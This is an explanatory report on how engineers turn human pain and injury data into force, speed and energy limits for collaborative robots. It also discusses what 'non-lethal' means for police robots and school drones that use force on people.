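Pain also depended on how concentrated the force was. On soft tissue, pressure built up under the corners and edges of the probe, and some volunteers felt the pain exactly where the pressure was highest. Earlier researchers had found that smaller probes start to hurt at much lower forces. Muttray and colleagues therefore recommend considering peak pressure as well as force, especially where a robot has edges.

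In 12,047 measurements that stopped at the pain threshold, Muttray and colleagues found 16 small bruises, on ten people, and a few scrapes. These appeared only after repeated presses on the same spot, so repetition probably caused them. This is good evidence that the pain threshold is a cautious stand-in for the injury threshold in healthy adults, at least when a blunt object presses slowly.

It is much weaker evidence about anyone else. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over easily to people who are ill. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise well before feeling pain, and someone with nerve damage may feel nothing. No children took part. Forty of the volunteers were metalworkers, who could generally take more pressure than the others, and some people who were afraid of pain declined to take part. Muttray and colleagues consider this acceptable because the limits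 are for industrial workers, who are probably less anxious about small knocks. That is a fair defence for limits used in a factory, but a household robot's owner might be 85 or have a toddler.

The study also left out the eyes and the larynx because testing them could have caused medical harm. As a result, it has no measurements for some of the parts of the body where a small force could do the most damage.

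The German machine pressed slowly, but robots can also hit people quickly. The international limits at least double the permitted force when contact lasts less than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates short loads better. Zanella and colleagues cite newer experiments that directly measure force thresholds in controlled impacts, and others that separate the start of pain from the most pain people will accept. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, researchers tested 90 men at 15 body sites and found that pain began at pressures between about 65 and 196 newtons per square centimetre. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of their skin and found four cases of scratching and no severe damage. These results support using pain as a cautious limit, but because only men were tested, the study doesn't show whether the same limits would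 protect women, whose thresholds in the German study were lower.

Sharp objects need separate limits. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle, which causes sharp pain at an energy where a foam ball may cause none. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the German Aerospace Center tested robot-held tools, such as screwdrivers and knives, on soft materials, including lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools went in deeply.

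None of these experiments tested what happens when a push knocks somebody over. The volunteers in the German pain study leaned on supports that held them in position, and Haddadin and colleagues left later impacts, such as hitting the floor, for future research. For an old person with brittle bones, hitting the floor may well be more dangerous than the robot's push.

### How robots have killed people at work

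Workplace deaths suggest that clamping is the main danger in practice. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a national register of fatal work injuries. A machine or other object caught or crushed the person in 25 of these cases (61%) and struck the person in only 5 (12%). Another six were transport accidents, including some in which vehicles hit pedestrians.

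Layne's summary gives a different impression because it describes 78% of the deaths as robots "striking" people. He based that figure on the written accounts, counting every case in which a robot moving under its own power touched the person who died, which would include a robot crushing somebody against a wall. The injury codes are a better guide to how people died, although the percentages are rough because there were so few deaths.

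The total is uncertain as well. EHS Today reported that researchers at the same US institute had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, more deaths in fewer years than in Layne's count. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and Layne had to find his cases by searching for words such as "robot" and "driverless". A stricter or looser search could easily change the number.

CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) describes an early example of clamping. A worker had entered a robot's work area, where the back of the moving robot and a fixed pole formed what the investigators called a "pinch point". Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger. Limiting the grip force of the robot's hand would not have changed the force at its back.

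Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which don't need low force limits as long as people stay outside the cage. But people do go inside, and at least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne recommends switching the robot off completely and locking the power supply before anyone goes near it. For a large machine, this is more sensible than trying to make its full strength harmless.

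Nonfatal injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in that state alone. About 85% involved only medical care or no more than seven days off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, which can happen without the robot touching the person. Suresh and colleagues classify roughly three quarters of the claims as involving arms in collaborative applications, but they relied on accounts of one to three sentences, so this does not show that force-limited arms caused the injuries. Fingers are a particular concern among severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of reports to the US workplace safety regulator, recommends sensors that can detect individual extremities and measures to make finger amputations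 less likely.

### Is there a lethal number?

No single force, speed or energy separates harmless contact from lethal contact. Haddadin and colleagues estimate that 660 newtons breaks the upper jaw, while a trapped forehead withstands 3,500. A two-tonne robot moving at 2 metres per second is unlikely to kill somebody whose head can recoil but could kill somebody it pins to a wall. The needle and the foam ball show that energy alone doesn't predict injury either. To predict an injury, an engineer has to know which part of the body the robot will hit, the area and duration of contact, whether the person can move away and how fragile they are.

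A force that is almost always harmless is easier to find. If a robot pressed with something blunt and never exceeded about 9 newtons, around 90% of the German volunteers would have felt no pain, even at the jaw muscle. But lifting a two-litre bottle of milk takes about 20 newtons, so a robot with this cap on everything it does would be nearly useless in a kitchen. Engineers therefore set different limits for different parts of the body, then work out how fast the robot may move near each. Even a very low cap would not rule out killing, because a soft robot hand resting on a baby's nose and mouth could suffocate the baby with less force than it takes to hurt an adult's jaw.

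## How does an injury threshold become a limit that a controller obeys?

A robot's controller cannot set the force of a collision, because that force also depends on the body the robot hits. It also cannot soften a fast blow once contact begins, as the crash tests showed and as Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues also argue in *Safe Robot Reflexes*. An engineer therefore has to convert a limit in newtons into a limit on something the robot can control before contact, usually its speed.

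The international standard for collaborative robots converts an injury threshold into a controller limit with a model that uses only school physics. The force limits fed into the model come from the pain experiments.

### From force to speed

We can model the robot as a block of mass m_R sliding towards a person at speed v₀. The part of the body it hits is another block, of mass m_H, standing still. A spring between them represents the soft tissue. The spring's stiffness, k, is the force needed to compress it by one metre.

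On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body away until both blocks are moving at the same speed, v*. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the body is at its greatest. If nothing else pushes on the blocks, their total momentum stays the same:

m_R v₀ = (m_R + m_H) v*

The robot started with a kinetic energy of ½ m_R v₀². The two blocks moving together have ½ (m_R + m_H) v*², which is less, and the difference has gone into the spring. Substituting for v* gives

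energy in the spring = ½ m v₀², where m = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Engineers call m the *reduced mass*. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two expressions for the energy equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(k m)

The standard derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and the body don't bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) object in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* that the limit is too cautious because most real collisions involve some bounce. Zanella and colleagues reply that the formula doesn't need the assumption. This seems right, because the force peaks before any bounce begins. The model may still be wrong for other reasons, such as treating tissue as a perfect spring.

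For the chest, the standard sets a limit of 140 newtons on sustained contact, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg, according to the table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint. A brief impact may reach twice the sustained force, or 280 newtons. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 8 kg, and the speed limit is

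280 / √(25,000 × 8) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

This is less than half of normal walking speed. In the model, such an impact pushes the chest in by about 11 millimetres, and the force peaks 28 milliseconds after contact.

Now suppose the person has their back against a wall. Their chest cannot move away, which has the same effect as giving it an infinite mass, so the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 10 kg. The robot may also keep pressing, so the engineer has to use the limit of 140 newtons. The speed limit falls to

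140 / √(25,000 × 10) = 0.28 metres per second

Halving the force limit causes most of this drop. Preventing the chest from recoiling makes a fairly small difference, because a 40 kg chest would not recoil much even if it were free to move.

It makes a very large difference for a hand. The speeds below come from the standard's figures and the formula, again for an effective robot mass of 10 kg. The limits for a free body part use the doubled force, except for the face, for which the standard does not allow doubling.

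| Body part | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Speed limit if free (m/s) | Speed limit if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

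A robot knocks a free hand aside because the hand is so light, but a hand pinned to a table takes the whole blow. The body masses in the standard differ from the parts' actual weights. The thigh is given 75 kg, a person's full weight, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back.

Zanella and colleagues point out that, for sustained contact, the standard lowers the force limit but leaves the body's mass unchanged, as if a trapped hand could still recoil. In the example, this would allow the robot to approach a trapped hand at 0.68 metres per second and press on it with nearly 600 newtons, more than four times the limit. They recommend treating the body's mass as infinite wherever clamping is possible, as the last column of the table does.

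The figure for the neck also looks doubtful. The formula allows a robot to hit a free neck about nine times as fast as a face, partly because the standard treats the neck as light and easily pushed aside. But the German pain study never tested the larynx, so an engineer should not apply this limit to the throat.

### How heavy is a robot arm?

The formula also uses the robot's effective mass. The standard's estimate of this, half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the robot is carrying, is easy to calculate but often wrong.

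The effective mass of a uniform 9 kg rod hinged at one end depends on the direction of the push. If somebody pushes the free end sideways, the rod moves as easily as a 3 kg block, because the parts near the hinge hardly move. If they push the free end straight towards the hinge, the rod does not move at all, so its effective mass is infinite. The standard's estimate is 4.5 kg in both cases. This is too high for the sideways push, so the speed limit is lower than necessary, and far too low for the push towards the hinge, so the speed limit is dangerously high.

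For an arm with several joints, the effective mass in the direction u is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The formula describes a one-newton push on the hand in direction u. Multiplying u by Jᵀ converts the push into torques at the joints. M⁻¹ converts the torques into accelerations of the joints, and J converts those into an acceleration of the hand. Multiplying by uᵀ then gives the part of that acceleration in the direction of the push. Mass is force divided by acceleration, so the effective mass is one divided by the result. M and J both change as the arm bends, so the effective mass depends on the robot's posture.

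The standard's estimate of effective mass is unsafe whenever the real value is higher. Suppose an engineer estimates 5 kg for a robot whose effective mass is actually 10 kg when it hits somebody's chest. The formula then allows a speed of 0.84 metres per second, at which the force reaches about 376 newtons, a third above the limit. For a free hand, the same mistake raises the speed limit by only about 3%, because the hand's small mass dominates the calculation. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the standard's estimate was often too cautious but missed hazards in some postures. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports the same problem and favours the posture-dependent mass.

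A robot with more joints than its task requires can use the spare ones to move into a posture that reduces the real mass behind a blow to a nearby person. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to get a similar reduction from software. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as though it had a fraction of its effective mass, and they put this lower mass into the speed formula. In a simulation with the mass halved, a three-jointed arm finished its task in 2.84 seconds, compared with 3.86 seconds under a conventional controller.

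Using software to make a 10 kg arm imitate a 5 kg arm is risky if Vorndamme and colleagues are right that the motors cannot reduce the force of the first impact. The arm would then hit the chest with 376 newtons, the same force as the arm whose mass the engineer got wrong. The software might react in time when the arm hits a soft body part, since the force on a chest takes 28 milliseconds to peak, but the force of a blow to the head peaks much sooner. The simulation of the three-jointed arm cannot show whether the software would reduce the force of an impact, because the arm stops more than two metres short of the person.

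### Looking up the limit

Once the engineer has a speed limit, the controller must enforce it. The simplest way is to look up the limit continually and slow the arm whenever it exceeds the limit. Haddadin and colleagues proposed a supervisor of this kind in 2012. The principle is in the title of one of their papers, *A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause*, which Zanella and colleagues cite.

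One supervisor uses injury data directly, without a pain threshold or a spring model. The data come from experiments that measure the damage done by objects of different shapes and masses at different speeds. As the arm moves, the supervisor calculates its effective mass at the point that might hit somebody. It then finds the highest speed at which an object of that shape and mass would cause no more than an acceptable injury, and slows the arm to that speed if necessary. This handles sharp edges better than a general formula does, provided that the researchers have tested a similar edge. For an unfamiliar tool, the engineer has to choose the nearest shape in the data, which may not cause the same injuries.

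### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* provides a mathematical guarantee that the robot stays within its limit. It is a common way to build the safety filters described earlier, which change a command as little as possible. In this application the engineer usually limits the robot's kinetic energy, K, which comes to the same thing as limiting its speed if the mass is known. The barrier function is the amount of energy still available:

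h = K_max − K

The robot is within its limit as long as h is not negative. The filter ensures that

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The available energy may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may shrink, and it can never become negative. (Formally, h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt).)

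If a motor pushes a block with force F while the block moves at speed v, the block gains kinetic energy at the rate F v. The condition therefore becomes a limit on the force. At each time step, the filter takes the force that the main controller wants, F_des, and chooses F to

minimise (F − F_des)², subject to F v ≤ α (K_max − K)

For the 10 kg robot approaching a free chest with a speed limit of 0.63 metres per second, K_max is about 1.96 joules. (A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple by one metre.) Suppose α is 5 per second and the main controller commands 20 newtons. At 0.2 metres per second, the filter would allow up to 44 newtons, so it passes the command unchanged. At 0.5 metres per second, it allows only about 7 newtons. At the speed limit it allows none, and the robot coasts.

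A real arm has several motors, so F becomes a list of torques. The constraint is still linear in the torques and the objective is still quadratic, so this is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every time step. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) is one of the studies to test this approach in experiments.

The guarantee holds only if the robot starts within its limit, so a sudden drop in the limit can break it. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second when the person bends down and their face comes within reach. The limit falls to 0.14 metres per second, and h becomes negative. The filter brakes the arm with about 12 newtons, but at this setting of α it needs nearly half a second to remove 90% of the excess energy. By then the arm may have hit the person's face. The engineer can choose a larger α, which makes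 the robot brake harder, or lower the limit while the person is still some distance away.

### Energy tanks

A *virtual energy tank* is a number in the controller's memory that limits how much energy the motors can add to the arm. When the motors speed the arm up, the controller subtracts the energy they add from this number, and when they slow it down, the controller adds back the energy they remove. If a command would take the number below a fixed minimum, the controller reduces the command.

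Benzi and colleagues do this by multiplying the whole command by a factor s, so that the arm pushes less hard but in the same direction. At each time step, their controller chooses the s closest to 1 that satisfies

T − s P Δt ≥ ε

Here T is the energy in the tank, P is the power that the full command would deliver, Δt is the length of the time step and ε is the floor, the minimum energy the tank must keep. Every joule of kinetic energy K that the arm gains comes out of the tank, so T + K stays constant. If the arm starts at rest and the tank starts at K_max + ε, the arm's kinetic energy cannot exceed K_max. In the simulation, the tank held 5.0 joules with a floor of 3.4, which left 1.6 joules for moving near a person's chest.

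The main advantage of an energy tank is that the controller can calculate power from force and velocity alone, without the robot's mass. The method also works when a neural network generates the commands. Zanella and colleagues describe a learning agent trained under a tank's energy limit.

Benzi and colleagues report that their simulated robot often moved faster than the standard's speed limit while keeping to its energy limit, and they conclude that the speed limit is too strict. However, their energy limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to a force of 280 newtons on the chest, while their speed limit of 0.29 metres per second comes from 140 newtons. Using 280 newtons for both would double the speed limit, so at least part of the gain comes from the difference in force. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also describes energy limits as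 generally less conservative than limits on force or velocity. This may be true, but Benzi and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence for it.

This method caps the robot's total kinetic energy at the amount the tissue can safely absorb, as if the person were always trapped. That is stricter than necessary when the person can move. A free chest would recoil, leaving some of the energy in the motion of the two bodies, which is why the barrier function example allowed 1.96 joules instead of 1.6.

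The simulation also tested the easier case, a rising limit. Halfway through, the nearest body part switched from the chest to the shoulders, and the limit rose to 2.5 joules. If the limit had fallen, the robot might already have had more energy than the new limit allowed, like the arm near the face. Benzi and colleagues leave a formal proof of safety during these switches to future work.

### Why an energy limit is not enough

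A robot can stay within an energy limit whether it releases the energy slowly or all at once. Suppose its hand is resting against somebody's chest and it has 1.6 joules available. If the motors deliver that energy over one second, the average power is 1.6 watts and the person feels a gentle push. If they deliver it in 20 milliseconds, the average power is 80 watts and a 10 kg arm jumps from rest to nearly 0.6 metres per second.

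Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend limiting power as well. Some controllers do this by adding damping, which resists fast motion, and others use a "valve" that restricts how quickly energy can leave the energy tank. With a limit of 5 watts, the arm would need at least 0.32 seconds to gain its 1.6 joules, which gives a collision detector time to react. Combining the two limits is hard. In one design that Zanella and colleagues describe, a tank with barrier functions can strictly enforce a chosen maximum for power but not for energy at the same time, which makes it hard to show that the robot complies with the standard.

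They also warn against the common mistake of assuming that any tank makes a robot safe. Control engineers call a system *passive* if it cannot generate unlimited energy by itself. A tank with any finite balance makes a robot passive, which helps keep it stable when it touches something unfamiliar. But an engineer could fill the tank with so much energy that its balance never reaches the floor. The proof of passivity would still be valid, but the tank would not protect anyone.

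Limits on kinetic energy and power also fail to prevent a slow squeeze. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an arm that is pressing on somebody without moving delivers no power, however hard it presses. The speed formula has the same blind spot, because it assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact. If they keep pushing a trapped person with a steady force P, the peak force becomes

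P + √(P² + k m v²)

At the speed limit for a trapped chest, 0.28 metres per second, a steady push of 50 newtons raises the peak force from 140 to about 199 newtons. Many controllers act like a stretched spring, pushing harder the further the arm is from its target, so a robot may keep increasing the force if its target lies behind a person.

The energy tank in the simulation doesn't limit how hard the arm can squeeze a person either. When outside contact slows the arm, Benzi and colleagues' controller returns the lost energy to the tank so that a collision doesn't leave the robot sluggish. The limit therefore covers the arm's kinetic energy but not the energy that goes into squeezing. The engineer has to cap the static force separately or use a collision detector, which works well when the force builds slowly.

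The robot then needs a safe response to the contact. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, the only standardised response is to stop, but an arm that stops rigidly while holding someone against a wall keeps them there. Vorndamme and colleagues propose sorting collisions into classes and choosing a reaction for each, such as letting the arm support its own weight but otherwise give way. They consider using machine learning to choose the reaction incompatible with current safety standards, because it cannot guarantee that the chosen reaction won't put a person's life at risk.

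### What the controller has to know

All of these methods enforce a limit that somebody has to supply, and the right limit depends on the situation. The robot needs to identify the body part it might hit, determine whether that part is free to move, and account for what it is carrying. A tool adds to the effective mass and can also concentrate the force. If the pressure limit were 100 newtons per square centimetre, a screwdriver with a 1 by 10 millimetre tip would reach it at only 10 newtons. In the chest example, a force limit of 10 newtons gives a speed limit of about 2 centimetres per second.

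Researchers often assume that the robot has this information. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, for instance, gave their simulated robot data on where the person was and which body part was nearest, and note that a real robot would need a suitable system to detect this. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial robots have no such system, partly because the technology is not reliable enough and partly because small firms prefer simple, cheap equipment. Engineers working with these robots therefore assume the worst case.

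Zanella and colleagues calculated the speed limits that injury thresholds impose on the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with nothing in its hand. Near a face that is free to recoil, the average limit is 0.22 metres per second when the controller uses the arm's real effective mass in each posture. It falls to 0.15 with the standard's estimate of the mass, and to 0.10 if the face might be trapped. At 0.10 metres per second, moving a cup one metre takes ten seconds. If the robot can't determine which body part it might hit, it has to obey the limit for the face everywhere.

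By one estimate, a robot that could recognise an arm or torso and rule out clamping could move more than ten times as fast. Recognising the body part is not enough on its own, because a robot that identifies a hand as the part it might hit, but uses the standard's mass and has to treat the hand as trapped, still has a limit only 14% of the best-informed robot's.

Relying on better sensors creates a new danger because the robot's safety then depends on them. If a camera system mistook a face for a chest, the 10 kg robot in the earlier example could hit the face at 0.63 metres per second with about 300 newtons, more than four times the limit. The slow robot avoids this danger because it always keeps to the limit for a face.

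A robot can recover some of the speed with simpler sensing. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most force-limiting methods assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers instead let the robot move quickly while people keep their distance, and apply the contact limits only when somebody comes close. The sensors then have to detect a person in time, but they don't have to distinguish a chin from a shoulder. This could recover much of the lost time for a robot that works mostly alone. It helps least with tasks that require the robot to come close to somebody, such as handing them a cup.

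## What does "non-lethal" mean when a robot is meant to use force on people?

Force limits for collaborative robots keep contact below the level that hurts. A robot meant to stop people cannot stay within such limits, because pepper gel that caused no discomfort would not stop anyone. Its designers have to choose a dose strong enough to overpower most people, and that dose will badly injure some of them.

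In practice, "non-lethal" means much less lethal than a gun, and the US military's definition allows for some deaths. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) applies the term to weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or equipment immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The department does not expect them to eliminate these risks, and its rules for developers, *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), state that the probability of killing need not be zero. *Brief History of the Evolutions of Counter-Personnel Non-Lethal Weapons*, from the US defence research centre DSIAC, explains that any such weapon in regular use will kill somebody, because bodies differ, devices malfunction and people misuse them.

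The term also describes the weapon, not the operation. Under the 2013 policy, commanders may use non-lethal weapons to make lethal ones more effective, and they don't have to try them first before shooting. Tear gas would still count as a non-lethal weapon if a robot used it to drive people out of a building and into gunfire.

### The risk of significant injury

The department measures how dangerous these weapons are by the medical care their targets need. A level 0 injury needs only basic first aid, which the injured person or a comrade can give. A level 1 injury needs emergency care, such as resuscitation, from a first responder. A level 2 injury needs hospital treatment, possibly including surgery. An injury is *significant* if it requires level 1 or 2 care, is permanent, or kills. The *risk of significant injury* is the probability that the weapon causes such an injury.

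Simonds (2014) gives an example in *Non-Lethal Weapons Human Effects*, a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Out of 1,000 people exposed to a weapon, 250 are injured. Of these, 14 have permanent injuries, and another 71 recover but need more than basic first aid. The risk of significant injury is therefore 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%.

Many weapons can injure people in several ways at once. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of a significant injury of each kind, Simonds combines them as

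1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For an imaginary flash-bang grenade, he assumes a 12% chance of broken ribs, about a 6% chance each of burns and permanent hearing loss, and smaller chances of damage to the lungs, liver and eyes. The combined chance of at least one of these injuries is about 29%. The formula assumes that the injuries are independent, but someone close to the grenade is likely to suffer several. If everyone who suffered another injury also had broken ribs, the combined chance could be as low as 12%.

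These numbers are teaching examples, not test results. Even so, a sample requirement in the slides accepts a risk of up to 15%, which many people would find surprising for a weapon called non-lethal.

The measure also puts death in the same category as an injury that needs an ambulance. A weapon with a risk of 8.5% might kill anywhere from 0 to 85 people in every 1,000. Anyone who wants to know whether a robot will kill needs a separate figure for deaths.

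Official descriptions of the measure don't agree either. In the 2012 instruction, the main text counts only injuries that need level 1 or 2 care, while the glossary adds permanent injury and death. *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions* (Rush, 2018), an explainer for the military, defines the risk as the probability of permanent injury when only basic first aid is available. *NATO and Intermediate Force Capabilities* (2022) uses a similar test, in which an injury that heals counts only if it needed more than first aid to prevent permanent damage.

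A person who collapses and gets emergency care they didn't need for a full recovery has a significant injury under the 2012 instruction but not under Rush's definition. In Simonds's example, the 14 permanent injuries would be significant under Rush's definition, but the other 71 would be significant only if they would have become permanent without further care. The risk of significant injury under Rush's definition could therefore be anywhere from 1.4% to 8.5%.

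### The person in front of the robot

Rush points out that the risk of significant injury is a property of a group, not of an individual. If a weapon significantly injures 1% of healthy adults and 20% of people with a heart condition, and 5% of its targets have a heart condition, the overall risk is about 2%, but each target's risk is either 1% or 20%. A robot that fired whenever the published risk was below 5% would fire at people in both groups. Rush therefore wants developers to specify which group a figure applies to. A figure for young soldiers, for example, would be badly misleading in a care home.

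A small risk to each person can also become a large one over many uses. If each use has a probability p of killing, the chance of at least one death in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon has a 0.1% chance of causing a death per use, the chance of at least one death in 1,000 uses is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the average number of deaths is one. Tonkens's pacifist robot, which never intentionally kills, could use this weapon with the same risk of death.

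A single user may never see such a death and may reasonably conclude that the weapon is safe. Mother Jones' *This cop trusted the Taser* (2026) describes Matt Masters, a Kansas City police officer who first used a Taser, a brand of stun gun, in the early 2000s and considered it safe and effective. Then another officer shocked Masters' 17-year-old son for more than 20 seconds. The boy's heart stopped. He survived, and doctors later attributed the cardiac arrest to the Taser.

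### Choosing the dose

Simonds explains the design problem with two curves. One shows the percentage of people a weapon stops at each dose, and the other shows the percentage it significantly injures. The dose might be the energy of a projectile, the loudness of a blast or the length of a shock. Designers look for a dose that is high on the stopping curve but low on the injury curve.

The table gives an invented example. Half of healthy adults stop at a dose of 10 units, and half are significantly injured at 80. The doses that stop or injure individuals vary around these values, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Frail people are injured at half the dose that injures healthy adults.

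| Dose | Healthy adults stopped | Healthy adults injured | Frail people injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20 | 84% | 2% | 16% |
| 40 | 98% | 16% | 50% |

Raising the dose from 10 to 20 units seems worthwhile for healthy adults, because the weapon stops 34 more in every 100 and injures only two more. Raising it from 20 to 40 stops another 14 and injures another 14. Even 20 units is a harsh dose for frail people.

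The dose needed to stop someone also varies. A thick coat may block part of the dose, and a drunk or drugged person may carry on through pain that would stop somebody else. The operator is then likely to fire again. But drugs also make people easier to kill, so the person who seems to need a second shock may be the least able to survive it. According to The Community Voice (2024), which carried an Associated Press investigation of deaths after police used force, many of those who died had taken drugs or alcohol or had medical conditions that made them more vulnerable.

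The risk of injury also depends on distance. In Simonds's simulation, a blunt projectile had about a 29% chance of penetrating the skin of the chest from 10 metres and under a 1% chance from 60 metres. A robot firing the same round would have to control its distance from the person, and it would be least safe at the short distances found indoors.

Lowering the dose does little to prevent injuries from falls. When a stun gun works as intended, the target's muscles lock and the person drops, often unable to break the fall. If one fall in 50 caused a significant injury, a stun gun used at the lowest dose in the table would injure about 1% of healthy adults through falls, ten times as many as it injured directly. The Equal Justice Initiative, citing an older Reuters investigation, reports that Taser's maker acknowledged only 24 deaths from its stun guns, 18 of them from falls.

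How dangerous a fall is depends on the surroundings. In November 2025 an English police officer used a Taser on Logan Smith, an 18-year-old who had run onto a motorway. He fell into a live lane, where a car hit and killed him. IOPC's *Avon and Somerset Police officer investigated for misconduct over Taser use*, a statement by the police watchdog, notes that the Taser appears to have worked normally. The US measure covers injuries that a weapon causes "directly", and it isn't clear whether that includes a death like this one. A robot deciding whether to fire would have to take the risk of such a death into account.

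### How many people die?

The best recent count comes from a team led by the Associated Press. *Lethal Restraint* (Alvarado Gamez, Bayly and colleagues, 2024) documents 1,036 deaths in the United States from 2012 to 2021 after police used physical force or weapons meant to be safer than firearms, so the count covers much more than stun guns and projectiles. According to PBS, medical officials ruled that police had caused or contributed to about half of the deaths. The true total is probably higher, because deaths are hard to verify and some agencies suppress information.

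About 100 recorded deaths a year is far fewer than the number of people US police shoot dead. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reports at least 1,201 killings by police in 2025, about 95% of them shootings. This fits the claim that the other methods are less lethal than guns. But these figures don't give the chance of death per use, because nobody has a reliable count of uses to divide by. The 0.1% in the earlier example is only an illustration, and a designer couldn't work out the real figure for a stun gun from these data.

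### Who decides to fire?

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot fitted with explosives to kill a sniper who had shot 12 officers, five of them fatally, according to Reason. A human controlled the robot throughout. A legal commentator quoted by the Future of Life Institute saw no legal difference between setting off the bomb and pulling the trigger of a sniper's rifle. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, said the choice of weapon doesn't necessarily change the constitutional test for police force.

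San Francisco's supervisors considered a policy in 2022 that would have let police kill with robots. EFF, a digital-rights group, campaigned against it, and by the end of the year the city had reversed course and banned deadly force by police robots. But EFF now considers that ban too narrow, because police can still arm robots with pepper spray, rubber bullets or a Taser. EFF wants cities to forbid all bodily harm by robots and drones.

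Axon, the company that makes the Taser, planned to put stun guns on drones for use against school shooters but paused the project after a public backlash. Roebuck (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, that Axon would become the only seller of Skydio's drones to US and Canadian police. This doesn't show that either company plans to arm them. However, Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no laws to protect them if police start using armed drones, so for now much depends on what the manufacturers choose to sell.

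A Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps drones in boxes inside schools, and when somebody presses a panic button, pilots in Austin fly them towards the attacker. According to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*, schools in three states were to have them in the 2026–27 academic year. The company aims to respond in 5 seconds, reach the shooter in 15 and incapacitate them in 60, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*.

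The company's own staff appear to decide when to use force. In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the company's director of tactical operations says the team would first try to talk to an armed child walking down a corridor. If somebody were already shooting, the pilots would immediately use pepper gel or fly the drone into the shooter. The company denies that AI operates the drones, and Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) also describes remote pilots deploying them at a Florida high school. The person who fires is therefore a private employee in another state, though the team stays in constant contact with the police.

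Ramming is also much more violent than "less lethal" suggests. Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, reports that the drones fly at up to 50 miles per hour indoors and can knock over a punching dummy. At that speed a two-pound drone has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, more than a hundred times what the cobot standard would allow in a collision with the chest. In the drop tests that Haddadin and colleagues cited, skull fractures were unusual below 50 joules. The drone would absorb some of the energy as it broke up, and a pilot might hit more slowly, but a full-speed blow to the face could do serious damage. That risk may be acceptable against somebody who is killing children, but hitting a pupil who was holding a phone would be a terrible mistake.

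### Should police robots use less-lethal force at all?

The main argument for these robots is that distance gives police more choices. An operator in another room can wait, as Arkin's military robot can. Welinder argues that police robots could make some threats less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a political-science blog, adds that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver a non-lethal one instead, which makes the Dallas bomb harder to justify.

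Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, starts from the fact that the state authorises police to use violence in certain circumstances, to keep the peace and to protect people from an immediate threat. Much of that justification disappears if only a robot is in danger, as it does with self-defence. Supporters of less-lethal robots can accept this, because they intend the robot to be used where police would otherwise shoot someone.

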